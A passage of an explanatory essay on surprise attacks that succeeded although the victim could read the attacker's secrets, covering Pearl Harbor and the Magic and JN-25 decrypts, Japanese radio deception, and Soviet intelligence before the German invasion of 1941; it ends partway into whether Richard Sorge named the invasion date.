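# Surprise attacks that succeeded although the victim could read the attacker's secrets

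## What does it mean to be surprised by an attacker whose secrets you can read?

A surprise attack is one whose occurrence, time, place or method the victim did not expect in time to prepare. Several of the best-known victims were reading the attacker's secrets at the time. The Soviet Union had agents inside the German government when Germany invaded in June 1941, and American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams when Japanese aircraft bombed Pearl Harbor that December. Israel had a source close to the Egyptian president when Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, and it reportedly had a copy of the plan that Hamas carried out in October 2023. Scholars of intelligence have long asked how such good access can fail to give warning. The question now arises for AI systems too, because researchers can read part of what goes on inside them.

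Surprise at the start of a war usually succeeds. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, lists thirteen attempts in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, all of which succeeded. Gat presents the list as complete and gives little weight to the objection that an attacker who finds the victim alert can wait. The objection deserves more weight, because an attacker who goes ahead only when the victim looks unready will have an unbroken record of success, however many attacks good warning has put off. Attacks that were put off leave little trace, and Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, observes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warning tends to produce a non-event.

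### Whether, when, where and how

The political scientist Richard Betts broke surprise into four questions. A victim is surprised when it fails to appreciate "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike" (quoted in Arnold, *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*), and getting one of these wrong is enough. In 1944 German commanders were fully prepared for an Allied invasion of France, but the landings in Normandy still surprised them. In late 1941 American officials expected a Japanese attack and could name its likely British and Dutch targets, but none of their last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor, according to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*.

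Surprise is usually a matter of degree and exists in the victim's mind, as Wirtz points out in *Theory of Surprise*. The same fleet on the same course may surprise one admiral and not another. Surprise also depends on how early the warning comes. Grabo separates tactical warning, which comes when the attacking forces are already moving or can no longer be called back, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. A government that learns the exact time of an attack only an hour beforehand can make almost no use of that information.

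The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research organisation, reserves the term "fundamental surprise" for scenarios that nobody had considered possible. It classes Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war separately, as cases in which the victim had signals and misread them. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to the best-known book on Pearl Harbor, similarly described the attack as a failure of "a remarkably well-informed government" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

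### What an enemy can do and what it intends

An enemy's capability is what its forces could do, and its intention is what its leaders have decided to do with them. Capability is much easier to observe, because analysts can count tanks, watch supply dumps grow and notice when units leave their barracks. Grabo gives three reasons why political decisions are harder to observe: nobody can count them, leaders need to take hardly any political steps before they attack, and the steps they do take, such as threats or a burst of hostile propaganda, fit other purposes equally well.

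Even an army massed on the border doesn't prove that an attack is coming. Gat lists innocent explanations that victims have given for a build-up. It may be a way of bargaining. In 1990 American satellites could detect everything in Iraq's deployment, but both the United States and Kuwait took it for pressure over a disputed oil field. It may be an exercise, which is how the Soviet Union presented the troops that invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. It may also be a defensive move by a neighbour who fears an attack, or a show for that neighbour's own public. In many crises one of these explanations is correct and no war follows.

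A state could ignore the enemy's intentions and prepare for whatever the enemy is able to do. Grabo partly supports this approach, arguing that a sudden build-up beyond any defensive need makes the use of force probable. But permanent readiness is expensive. Gat notes that reservists make up the bulk of Israel's army and that the country cannot keep them mobilised for long. Governments therefore want to know what the enemy has decided, and Grabo considers getting inside the enemy's decision-making councils the highest objective of any espionage service. Analysts without such access have to infer the decision from its outward effects. An inside source may also supply a date, which photographs of tank parks rarely do. In February 2022 American officials announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine and named a date that turned out to be two days off. Gat thinks that precision may indicate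 a senior source in the Russian leadership, though Washington had disclosed nothing about where the information came from.

### Codes, officials, wiretaps and captured plans

Inside access means any way of learning an adversary's secrets from within. An intelligence service with inside access always reads a particular channel (one stream of secrets), such as a foreign ministry's telegrams or a single agent's reports. The adversary has other channels, and each kind of access misses different things.

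Codebreakers can read messages the enemy never meant them to see, but only those sent in a cipher they have broken. In 1940, American analysts broke the Japanese cipher they called PURPLE, which let them read diplomatic messages. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, the Japanese army and navy used different codes from the diplomats and from each other. The navy also changed its codes several times in the months before the attack. Decryption and translation took time as well. Codebreakers also can't learn of an attack from the telegrams of diplomats who don't know about it, or from a fleet that keeps its radios off.

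Unlike a broken cipher, a recruited official can answer questions, describe who in the cabinet is wavering, or report that last month's plan has been abandoned. But the official knows only what colleagues reveal and can report only when it is safe, which may be long after the decision. The intelligence service must also consider that the official could be mistaken or working for both sides.

Wiretaps capture conversations as they happen, including the speakers' tone. But people who suspect they are being overheard can say things to mislead the listener, so even an accurate transcript can create a false belief. According to *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024), before October 2023 Hamas kept its real preparations to couriers and secure landlines, while its members spoke openly on compromised systems of a decision not to renew hostilities.

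A captured plan is the best source on how an enemy would attack, but a poor one on whether or when it will. Armed forces draw up plans that they never carry out, and a plan written a year ahead cannot contain a decision made later.

### Signal and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* founded the modern study of surprise attacks and gave it two of its basic terms, signal and noise. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a coming action or to an adversary's intention to take it. Noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence that competes with the signal for attention. Wohlstetter blamed the failure at Pearl Harbor more on an excess of noise than on a lack of signals.

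Even a genuine, perfectly decrypted telegram is noise if it concerns something other than the attack. Arnold reports that the intelligence scholar Michael Handel traced noise to three sources. The first is the enemy, who creates noise through deception and through honest disagreement among its leaders. When they are divided, accurate reports about them will contradict one another. The second is the international situation, because another crisis can absorb everyone's attention or a long calm can come to seem permanent. The third is the victim's own assumptions about what the enemy wants and can do.

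Better access does not by itself make warnings easier to recognise, because a service that collects more useful reports will usually collect more misleading and irrelevant ones too. Grabo describes how a crisis brings in many rumours, messages from cranks, planted stories and untranslated foreign newspapers. One hazard is false confirmation, where two reports seem independent but come from the same source. Plentiful evidence can even make analysts doubt that an attack is coming, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise to hide it better.

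Another risk of secret sources is what Wirtz lists as the "Ultra syndrome", the habit of relying too heavily on a clandestine source because it has proved useful before. The name refers to Allied codebreaking in the Second World War. People with this habit may give too little weight to warnings from elsewhere, and may be reassured when their favourite source contains nothing alarming. How much that should reassure them depends on how likely the source was to carry news of an attack.

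### The six conditions

Access to an attacker's secrets prevents surprise only if six things go right in order. Suppose a restaurant owner fears that the head chef will quit and take the kitchen staff along, and the owner can read the chef's work email. There are still six ways the owner could lose them all.

1. The plan must exist. The owner reads every message on Monday and finds nothing, because the chef only makes up her mind on Thursday, after a quarrel about wages.
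2. The plan must pass through the channel. The chef arranges the whole thing on her private phone, and the work account contains orders for fish.
3. Someone must read it in time. The chef does mention it in a work email, late on Friday. The owner checks the account on Mondays, and on Saturday the kitchen is empty.
4. Someone must tell it apart from false reports. The account also contains a recruiter's offers, a waiter's jokes about quitting and a rumour that the pastry cook is leaving. The owner spends the week placating the pastry cook.
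5. The people in charge must believe it. The owner finds a message that gives Saturday as the chef's last day and takes it for a bid for higher pay, since she has no savings and would be mad to go.
6. They must act on it. The owner believes the message, cannot find another cook in two days, fears that a confrontation would bring on the walkout, and does nothing.

Other writers have drawn up similar chains. Thomas Mahnken's, which appears in the US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, starts with collecting evidence of an enemy action, continues with interpreting it and presenting it to decision-makers, and ends with their choosing the right response. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, groups failures under analysis, communication and political reception. Neither scheme separates the first two conditions, which matter a great deal to anyone who relies on inside access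 because no codebreaker can extract a decision that nobody has taken or a message that nobody has sent. Ikani also insists that warning succeeds by degrees, so a late or incomplete one may still reduce the damage. Even so, if each of the six conditions held nine times in ten, given the ones before it, all six would hold only about 53 per cent of the time.

An attacker may plan for months before its leaders decide to attack. Admiral Yamamoto began planning for an attack on Pearl Harbor in January 1941, but the Japanese General Staff resisted until October. Arnold concludes that the United States could not have known of the intention before then because Japan's leaders had not yet formed it. Leaders can also change their decisions, so an agent who accurately reports a planned attack may get a reputation for false alarms if they postpone it.

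Handel described a paradox that helps explain why victims disbelieve the plans they discover. The riskier an operation, the less likely it seems to the victim, and the less risky it therefore becomes. Wirtz explains that a weak attacker takes the risk of a surprise attack because it could never win against an alert defence. The stronger side learns of the plan but judges it as if its own forces would be ready. On that assumption the plan is absurd, so the stronger side takes no precautions, which gives the plan a chance. The victim's reasoning may even be partly sound. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that the Vietnamese communists meant to set off a popular uprising in the South. The analysts judged correctly that the population would not rise, but the communists attacked anyway.

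A victim may also fail to act on a warning. American forces in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor about nine hours before Japan attacked them, yet Japanese pilots still found American aircraft lined up wingtip to wingtip. Arnold cites the episode to show how slowly an organisation changes its routines. Leaders may also hold back on purpose, because mobilising is costly and can look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

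### Why the signals look clearer now

Anyone who studies these attacks already knows how they ended, and that knowledge distorts judgment. The CIA (1999) described experiments that measured this effect. In one, five groups of twenty people read the same 150-word description of the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes. The group that wasn't told the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent. A group told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Across six such experiments, with 547 participants, belief that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to answer as though they did not know the result made little difference.

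An intelligence agency has an obvious interest in this finding, and the participants were students reading short summaries. When the chapter's author tried to repeat one of the experiments with a few working analysts, the results leaned the same way but were not clear-cut. The basic effect is still hard to dismiss, and it supports Wohlstetter's remark that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes a passage in which Wohlstetter went further, saying that in December 1941 there had also been a good deal of evidence for the wrong interpretations.

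In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) judges the victims more harshly, finding that they missed many chances to react to unmistakable warnings in Pearl Harbor, Korea and the Arab-Israeli wars. The experiments cannot settle that disagreement, because they show that people overrate how predictable events were on average, and a particular attack may still have been predictable. The CIA chapter suggests testing individual cases by asking whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information. If Kuwait had given up the oil field in 1990 and the Iraqi army had gone home, people might now cite the same satellite pictures as a clear example of a bluff.

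## What did the Magic decrypts tell American leaders before Pearl Harbor, and what did they leave out?

By the autumn of 1941 American officials could read most of what Japan's Foreign Ministry sent to its embassy in Washington, often within a day, but almost nothing that the Japanese navy sent to its ships. The navy was preparing the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the diplomats whose messages the Americans could read knew nothing about it. Historians agree on this but disagree on whether the diplomatic telegrams still contained enough to point to Hawaii, and on whether the naval messages would have done so if anyone had been able to read them.

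### Breaking Purple

Japanese embassies enciphered their most important telegrams on a machine the Americans called Purple, which changed its substitution alphabet with every letter typed. In a 1991 article on HistoryNet, David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, describes how the Americans solved it. An earlier machine, which they called Red, had scrambled the six vowels and the twenty consonants of the Latin alphabet as separate groups. Vowels are much more frequent than consonants in romanised Japanese, which helped a small team at the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service solve Red. Purple telegrams first appeared in February 1939, and the Red traffic gradually stopped over the next three months.

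Purple also divided the alphabet into six letters and twenty, but the six were no longer just the vowels. The analysts solved the six within a few weeks and needed more than a year for the twenty. They worked mainly by guessing the wording of a telegram and testing the guess against the cipher text. Some guesses were easy. Tokyo often sent the same telegram to several embassies, using Red for some and Purple for others, so the Red version supplied the text of the Purple one. Many dispatches began "I have the honor to inform Your Excellency". Occasionally the State Department provided the full text of a note that the Japanese ambassador had delivered.

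With enough matched text, the analysts could look for the regular intervals at which the machine stepped from one alphabet to the next. On 20 September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan, a statistician, spotted the intervals that proved the team's theory of the machine. A week later the team handed in its first two solved telegrams. It then built two working copies of Purple for $684.65. The Japanese changed the machine's settings every day, but Francis Raven, a naval lieutenant, soon found a pattern in the changes.

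### The codes that the Americans could not read, or read late

Only embassies had Purple machines. Consulates, including the one in Honolulu, used lesser systems such as J-19, a code with a scrambling key that changed daily. Purple was harder to break than J-19 but easier to keep reading afterwards. According to Kahn, the Americans recovered all but 2 or 3 per cent of the Purple keys and solved most Purple telegrams within hours. They never solved 10 to 15 per cent of the telegrams in the J codes, and the rest took an average of a week to reach a reader.

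Decrypted telegrams still had to be translated, and few Americans knew Japanese well enough to do it, so many went untranslated. Robert Hanyok, a former historian at the US National Security Agency, reports in a 2009 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that between 1 November and 7 December 1941 the Americans translated 59 per cent of the Purple telegrams between Tokyo and Washington and 16 per cent of those in J-19.

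The Japanese navy's main operational code, which the Americans came to call JN-25, relied instead on a code book that gave a five-digit number for each word or phrase. Before sending a message, the clerk took more numbers from a book of random digits and added them to the code numbers, digit by digit and without carrying, so that 48217 plus 73956 became 11163. A codebreaker had to strip off the added numbers and then work out what each code number meant.

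American analysts had learned to strip off the encipherment, but they knew few of the code groups' meanings. Hanyok says they had recovered about 8 per cent of some 50,000 code groups by the time of the attack. *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008), an earlier study, puts the share at about 10 per cent of a smaller code book. Both figures come to roughly 4,000 groups, most of them digits and stock phrases from routine reports of ship movements. Hanyok compares the analysts' work to reading a foreign text with a dictionary that defines one word in ten, chosen at random. Kahn estimates that they could understand 10 to 15 per cent of each message.

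### Who read Magic, and how they read it

Magic was the cover name for intelligence from Japan's diplomatic telegrams. The codebreakers decrypted and translated fifty to seventy-five telegrams a day. Intelligence officers chose the most important, had fourteen copies of each typed and carried them in locked briefcases to a few people: the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the heads of the Army and Navy, the chiefs of their war planning staffs and a few intelligence officers. The courier pointed out the critical passages, explained obscure references, took the papers back and burned them. A few copies went into the files.

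The leaders who read Magic valued it highly. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, treated it like a witness testifying against his own side, and when a mix-up kept it from President Roosevelt for a few days in November, he asked for it. But hardly anyone had the job of analyzing the telegrams together. Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* describes a system that did little more than decrypt, translate and forward them. Only one officer in Army intelligence, Colonel Rufus Bratton, was apparently trying to combine the various sources on the Far East and draw conclusions from them. The senior readers had a few minutes with each batch and had to compare it with earlier ones from memory. Wohlstetter, in a passage quoted in the CIA review, adds that each reader assumed the others would interpret the telegrams the same way.

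American officials restricted access to Magic largely because they feared losing the source. After someone found a Magic telegram in a wastebasket in the Oval Office, the Army stopped sending Roosevelt the full texts for several months. In the spring of 1941 the Germans warned Tokyo that its diplomatic ciphers were insecure. Tokyo apparently ignored the warning, but the Americans learned of it and restricted Magic further. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker 2013), a study by a retired National Security Agency analyst, finds that from July 1941 Washington sent no intelligence taken directly from Magic to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, or to American commanders in the Philippines.

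Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, later argued that a Purple machine in Hawaii would have let the commanders there predict the attack. Kahn replies that the Americans in the Philippines had such a machine and Japan surprised them anyway. This is a good answer about Purple, since the embassy's telegrams contained no naval plans. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that Washington withheld the Honolulu consulate's telegrams, because those concerned Kimmel's own ships.

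### What the telegrams contained

The table gives the most important telegrams in the order in which the Japanese sent them. The dates come from Parker, Kahn and Johnson.

| Content | Sent | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo asks the Honolulu consulate to divide the Pearl Harbor anchorage into areas when reporting ships | September | October |
| Tokyo tells its Washington embassy that Proposal B will be its final offer if Proposal A fails | 5 November | 5 November |
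| Tokyo asks Honolulu to report on ships in harbour twice a week | 15 November | 3 December |
| Tokyo explains how embassies should destroy their cipher machines | 15 November | 25 November |
| Tokyo sets up the "winds" code in two telegrams | 19 November | 26 and 28 November |
| Tokyo gives its Washington embassy until 29 November to reach agreement | 22 November | 22 November |
| The ambassador in Washington urges Tokyo to break off relations formally before acting | 26 November | 29 November |
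| Tokyo has its ambassador in Berlin tell the Germans that war may come very soon | 30 November | 1 December |
| Tokyo orders its Washington embassy to burn most of its codes | 2 December | 3 December |
| Tokyo asks Honolulu whether the warships have torpedo nets | 2 December | 30 December |
| Honolulu replies that, in its opinion, the battleships have none | 6 December | 8 December |
| Tokyo announces a long reply to the United States in fourteen parts | 6 December | 6 December |

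The Americans translated telegrams about the negotiations quickly, several of them on the day Tokyo sent them. They took eighteen days to translate Tokyo's request for twice-weekly reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor, and twenty-eight to translate its question about torpedo nets. The delay was partly technical, because the Honolulu consulate had no Purple machine and Tokyo had to use another code, J-19, to write to it. The codebreakers were also overloaded, and they gave J-19 lower priority than Purple because they expected less from it.

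American officials could tell roughly when the crisis would come from the telegrams about negotiations. On 5 November Tokyo gave its ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, until 25 November to reach a settlement. It later extended the deadline to 29 November and added that afterwards "things are automatically going to happen", without telling Nomura what those things were.

Tokyo expected that foreign governments might cut off its telegrams in a crisis, so it set up the "winds" code, which told its diplomats to listen for a false weather forecast in the Japanese short-wave news. *West Wind Clear* (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008) lists the three phrases: "east wind rain" meant trouble with the United States, "north wind cloudy" trouble with the Soviet Union, and "west wind clear" trouble with Britain. American listening stations tried frantically to catch the forecast. Even if they had heard it in time,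 they would have learned only that relations were close to breaking, which was already plain from the deadlines.

The last important telegram was Japan's reply to the American terms of 26 November. Roosevelt read the first thirteen parts on the evening of 6 December. The fourteenth, which ended the negotiations, reached Washington's readers the next morning, along with an instruction to Nomura to deliver the whole note at one o'clock that afternoon. That was half past seven in the morning in Hawaii and the middle of the night in Manila. The delivery time was the closest Magic came to revealing when and where Japan would attack, but it suggested Hawaii only to someone who compared local times at the Pacific bases. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, decided to warn Hawaii, but he sent a telegram rather than telephoning, and it arrived after the attack. Hanyok thinks Marshall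 probably remembered that the Japanese had once listened in on tests of a scrambled telephone line to Honolulu.

### Where the American warnings pointed

American officials acted on the telegrams. On 24 November the Navy Department warned its Pacific commanders of a possible Japanese move in any direction, including toward the Philippines or Guam. Three days later it sent what it called a war warning, telling them to expect an aggressive move within days. That message listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra peninsula north of Malaya, and Borneo as possible targets, according to Parker's *A New View of Pearl Harbor*. A third warning followed on 29 November. In early December the department passed on the news that Japanese embassies had orders to burn their codes.

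These estimates were based on good evidence. Japan was about to attack Malaya and the Philippines, and American radio analysts had tracked the forces for those invasions as they gathered on Taiwan, in the Palau islands and along the Chinese coast. Since July the analysts in Hawaii had been reporting preparations for a move south. The warnings were therefore confident and largely correct about the Japanese offensive, but they omitted one target, Pearl Harbor.

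Kimmel therefore expected war to begin far to the west and held back patrol aircraft so that they would be ready for an American advance across the Pacific. The patrols that did fly from Hawaii searched mainly west and south. Japanese radio operators on Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, tracked these flights and noticed that nobody was searching to the north, and Tokyo passed this on to the approaching fleet.

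Whether Kimmel should have done more is still disputed. The historian Gordon Prange, whose verdict Johnson summarises, placed most of the blame on the commanders in Hawaii, arguing that they knew enough to be on alert whether or not anyone had named their base. A commander who learns that war is days away can send up patrols without knowing the target. The opposing argument is that aircraft and crews wear out, so commanders ration them according to where they think the danger lies.

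### How Japan hid the attack

Japanese planners kept the secret partly by withholding the plan from everyone who did not need it, including their own diplomats and officers. On 5 November Admiral Yamamoto issued the fleet's war orders in 700 printed copies, none of which contained the annex on Hawaii. Most of the strike force's senior officers did not officially learn the target until 17 November. The crews learned it about 23 November, when their ships were in a remote bay in the Kurile Islands and the navy had stopped their mail. Even the enciphered radio messages to the fleet never openly mentioned Pearl Harbor.

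The diplomats in Washington and Honolulu knew nothing of the target either, so, in Hanyok's words, they "sincerely relayed Tokyo's insincere negotiating points". An ambassador who believes in the talks will argue for them convincingly, and anyone reading his private telegrams home will see that he means what he says. That makes him ideal for passing on a planted story, which is false information that an attacker feeds to the victim, often through people who believe it.

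Keeping the embassy in ignorance hid the target from the readers of Magic much better than it hid the approach of war. On 26 November Nomura advised Tokyo to announce a formal break rather than simply "enter on scheduled operations", so he knew that some military action was coming. In a telegram that the Americans translated on 1 December, Tokyo discussed how to calm American suspicions and wanted the press to hear that "negotiations are continuing". By then Roosevelt and his advisers had written evidence that the talks were partly a cover.

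The Japanese navy had a harder problem, because American and British listening stations could follow ships without reading their messages. Each radio transmission carried a call sign that identified the sender, and a station could measure the direction the signal came from. The Japanese discovered this weakness in the summer of 1941, when a radio team aboard the carrier Soryu overheard a British station reporting the position of Japanese carriers near Taiwan. The planners feared that if the carriers simply fell silent before the attack, the Americans might guess that they had sailed.

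Hanyok reconstructs the Japanese deception from intercepted messages, captured papers and interviews with Japanese officers. From 8 to 13 November, the flagship Akagi and other ships exchanged practice signals with Tokyo three times a day, which accustomed American listeners to hearing them. When the ships left, their regular radio operators stayed behind at naval bases in Japan and kept transmitting under the old call signs. Experienced listeners could recognise an operator by the rhythm of his Morse, so using the regular operators made the false signals more convincing. Other aircraft moved to the empty airfields and imitated the carriers' training flights.

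The strike force sent no radio messages at sea. Crews removed fuses from their transmitters or slipped paper between the contacts of the Morse keys, and one communications officer put his key in a box and used the box as a pillow. The force could still receive orders because Tokyo broadcast each message several times on different frequencies and required no reply.

On 22 November an American station in the Philippines took a bearing on Akagi's call sign and placed the carrier at Sasebo, in south-west Japan. Akagi was actually in the Kuriles, in the far north. On 30 November, with the fleet well on its way to Hawaii, the station again heard the call sign from the direction of Sasebo. A single bearing shows direction but not distance, so these readings were weak evidence, and the Americans collected a dozen at most. The Americans still accepted them because they fitted what everyone already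 believed. Since 1927 American analysts had followed Japanese naval manoeuvres in which the main fleet waited at home for the Americans to cross the Pacific. Yamamoto had abandoned that strategy in January 1941, but American intelligence had not noticed.

The carriers' near-silence also seemed ordinary. The carriers had disappeared from the radio traffic in February and July 1941, and both times American analysts correctly concluded that the ships were near Japan. Kimmel counted seven such periods of uncertainty in the six months before the attack. On the morning of 7 December, about three hours before the attack began, the secretaries of state, war and the navy met to review the latest intelligence. A naval report in their folders placed all six of the attacking carriers at bases in Japan.

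### Was there a signal in Magic?

Kahn says Wohlstetter was wrong to blame the failure on noise, because there were no true signals for it to obscure. Japan never sent anybody a message saying that it would attack Pearl Harbor, so no codebreaker could have found one.

Kahn and Wohlstetter disagree partly about what "signal" means. Kahn reserves the word for a clear indication of the attack, while Wohlstetter also applies it to ambiguous evidence. Wohlstetter brought the two positions closer by conceding, in remarks the CIA review quotes, that no person or agency ever had all the signals at one moment and that officials did not know the exact day and hour of the attack. The remaining dispute is whether anything the Americans translated before 7 December should have made Hawaii stand out from Manila or Singapore.

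The best candidate for a warning is the September request to divide the Pearl Harbor anchorage into areas, because a bomber pilot would want to know exactly where each ship lay. But Kahn notes that officials at the time took the request as a sign of thorough spying or of a wish for shorter telegrams. Japanese consulates and agents also reported on ships in many other ports. Between 1 August and 6 December the Americans intercepted 59 such reports about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii, so anyone judging by the number of reports would have thought Manila a much likelier target than Pearl Harbor.

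That count is less persuasive than it looks because it treats a request for ships' exact positions in one harbour as the same kind of evidence as a routine report of a departure. Johnson reports that the request, which became known as the "bomb plot" message, struck some people as odd even then, and that they suspected it had to do with sabotage. Captain Laurance Safford, who headed the Navy's codebreaking unit, is said to have drafted a blunt warning to Kimmel about a possible attack, which Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the Navy's chief of war plans, blocked. If this account is right, at least one officer saw the danger in advance, and Kahn cannot dismiss every such reading of the message as hindsight. But Johnson cites no document for the draft, and Safford proved to be a poor witness on another matter.

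Kahn is more convincing about the target. The anchorage request alone was consistent with sabotage, a submarine attack or record-keeping, so it could have justified putting Hawaii on alert but not predicting an air raid. Wohlstetter's explanation works better for the material that the Americans had collected but were slow to use. If the telegrams of 15 November and 2 December had reached one analyst in time, that person would have seen the inquiries about Pearl Harbor grow more frequent and more specific as the deadline passed. In terms of the six conditions, the attack plan itself never passed through the diplomatic channel, but a few traces of it did, and nobody read them together in time.

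Safford's later testimony helped sustain the theory that Roosevelt knew of the attack and allowed it to bring the United States into the war. Safford maintained that the Navy had intercepted the "winds" forecast on 4 December and that someone had removed the evidence from the files. Hanyok and Mowry identify Safford as almost the only source for this story and date the real broadcast to 7 December. History News Network reports that they attribute accounts of an earlier broadcast to flawed or fabricated memory. No telegram that the Americans had translated named Pearl Harbor as a target, which also counts against the theory.

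### The naval messages nobody read in time

The Americans did intercept messages that came much closer to revealing the attack. Between early September and 4 December 1941, their Pacific stations recorded 26,581 Japanese naval messages, many of them in JN-25, and sent them to Washington, where hardly anyone could read them. Navy codebreakers translated some of them after the war, in 1945 and 1946, and Parker prints seventy-two of these translations.

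From early October to mid-November the strike force practised refuelling at sea almost every day. Three of its carriers arranged to carry extra fuel oil, some of it in drums on deck. In late October the fleet asked for about sixty more specialists to help adjust its torpedoes. A message of 4 November concerned torpedoes that two carrier divisions were to fire "against anchored capital ships" two days later. On 1 December a tanker reported that it was heading for a point in the open Pacific and would then continue east along the thirtieth parallel.

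None of these messages mentions Pearl Harbor, but together they narrow the possible targets considerably. The torpedo drills against anchored battleships imply a plan to strike a harbour, and the large amount of extra fuel implies that the harbour was far away. The main American battle fleet lay at Pearl Harbor. According to Parker, the drills would also have changed Kimmel's mind about torpedoes dropped from aircraft, which he was convinced could not run in the harbour's shallow water.

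Parker blames the failure to read these messages on the way the Navy used its codebreakers. About two thirds of the officers with this training, fifty-three in all, were in Washington, where they spent much of their effort on diplomatic telegrams. The Navy had agreed to share the Purple work with the Army, and the two services handled the traffic on alternate days. Twelve officers were in Hawaii and nine in the Philippines. The Hawaiian unit, reputedly the Navy's best, worked on a different naval code that yielded nothing. In effect, the success against Purple drew people away from JN-25, because the telegrams they could read each day brought the codebreakers attention from the White House and the naval code brought them none.

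Kahn regards Parker's argument as hindsight, and the objection has some force, because Parker already knew about the attack when choosing a few dozen messages out of more than 26,000. An analyst in November 1941 would have found reports of the torpedo drills among thousands of others about weather, supplies and personnel, and the same files contained extensive preparations for the real invasions farther south. But Kahn discusses two of the weaker items, the position of a tanker and the coded order "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208", which gave the date of the attack. He does not mention the drills against anchored ships, which are the most revealing item in the collection and need much less hindsight to interpret.

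Hanyok's figures offer some support for Parker's view that more people could have broken the code in time. The Americans had recovered about 3,800 code groups in the year before December 1941. They recovered another 2,380 in December alone, as they turned more of their effort to JN-25, and completed their first translation on 8 January 1942. By June they could read enough to anticipate the Japanese at Midway. An earlier start would have had a reasonable chance of succeeding by November, but nobody can be sure, because the outbreak of war also made the work easier by increasing naval traffic.

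Parker and Hanyok also disagree about the radio deception. Parker says the Americans did not know where the carriers were because they had too few codebreakers, not because of radio silence or deception. Hanyok considers the deception the key to the surprise. The two chief naval intelligence officers in Hawaii, Layton and Joseph Rochefort, insisted after the war that false signals could not have fooled them, and Layton eventually claimed that the station in the Philippines had misidentified Akagi's call sign. Hanyok answers that they expressed no doubt about any of the intercepts in their reports from before the attack.

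Both explanations can be right, because the deception depended on the code remaining unbroken. The false messages contained only dummy code groups and meaningless text. If analysts had been able to read JN-25, they would probably have noticed that these signals made no sense and found the real carriers in other messages. With only call signs and bearings, they could not tell whether an operator was transmitting from Akagi or from a desk in Sasebo.

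## Why did Soviet agents' reports fail to prepare Stalin for the German invasion?

Unlike American intelligence in 1941, Soviet intelligence had sources who heard about the coming attack itself. Agents in Tokyo, Berlin, Prague and Moscow reported that Germany was preparing to invade the Soviet Union. Some of them gave the right month, and the warnings reached Joseph Stalin in time. The first three of the six conditions therefore held. When German forces attacked on 22 June, they still caught much of the Soviet air force on the ground, and the Soviet army had not taken up its firing positions.

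Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and then divided Poland, which gave them a common border. Stalin hoped that Germany, Britain and France would wear one another out in a long war, but France fell in six weeks, and Hitler began to move troops east. Germany could not hide a build-up of that size, but Soviet leaders still had to work out what the troops were for. The Red Army's military intelligence service and the state security service, then called the NKGB, both had agents abroad who might find out.

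### What the agents could see for themselves

Richard Sorge, the most famous of the agents, was a German newspaper correspondent in Tokyo and a member of the Nazi Party who secretly worked for Soviet military intelligence. According to Oleson (2024), in *Richard Sorge*, he befriended Eugen Ott, the German ambassador, and often worked out of the embassy. The New York Review of Books reports that by the time the Japanese arrested him in October 1941, he had an office there and constantly saw secret papers. Sorge could therefore learn what the embassy knew, but the embassy had no part in planning the invasion. His information about it came from visiting officers and from what Ott heard from Berlin. Matthews, in *Meet a Bad Man Who Became a Truly Great Spy*, points out that Ott spoke regularly to Hitler, but this does not show that Hitler told him when the invasion would begin.

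Two agents in Berlin worked closer to the preparations. Harro Schulze-Boysen, code-named "Starshina", served in the German Air Ministry, and Arvid Harnack, code-named "Corsican", was an official in the Economics Ministry. Both hated the Nazis and admired the Soviet Union. Schulze-Boysen could watch the air force prepare from his post, but neither man was present when Hitler decided on war, and they depended on colleagues to learn of the decision and the date. Max Hastings (2015), in *The Secret War*, considers Moscow's order that their two networks work together a serious security mistake. Because the networks worked together, agreement between the two men was also weaker confirmation than it looked.

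Germany, like Japan, kept its plan from its own diplomats. Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet agent in the German embassy in Moscow, could see which orders the staff received but not the reasons for them. His ambassador, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, was hardly better informed. On the evening before the invasion, Schulenburg told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that his government was telling him nothing.

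The historian Stephen Kotkin's essay *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2017) describes the intelligence on Stalin's desk on 21 June as almost entirely hearsay, with hardly any stolen documents. Much of the hearsay was accurate, but readers in Moscow had little to check it against, and the Germans could influence it by choosing what to say in front of people who would repeat it.

### Did Sorge give the exact date?

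The telegrams that historians quote from the Soviet files don't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that Sorge named 22 June as the date of the invasion. The New York Review of Books, for example, says that in May he gave Moscow the exact date. The Soviet journalist Viktor Mayevsky, quoted by Spartacus Educational, wrote that Sorge was at first one day off and later exactly right.

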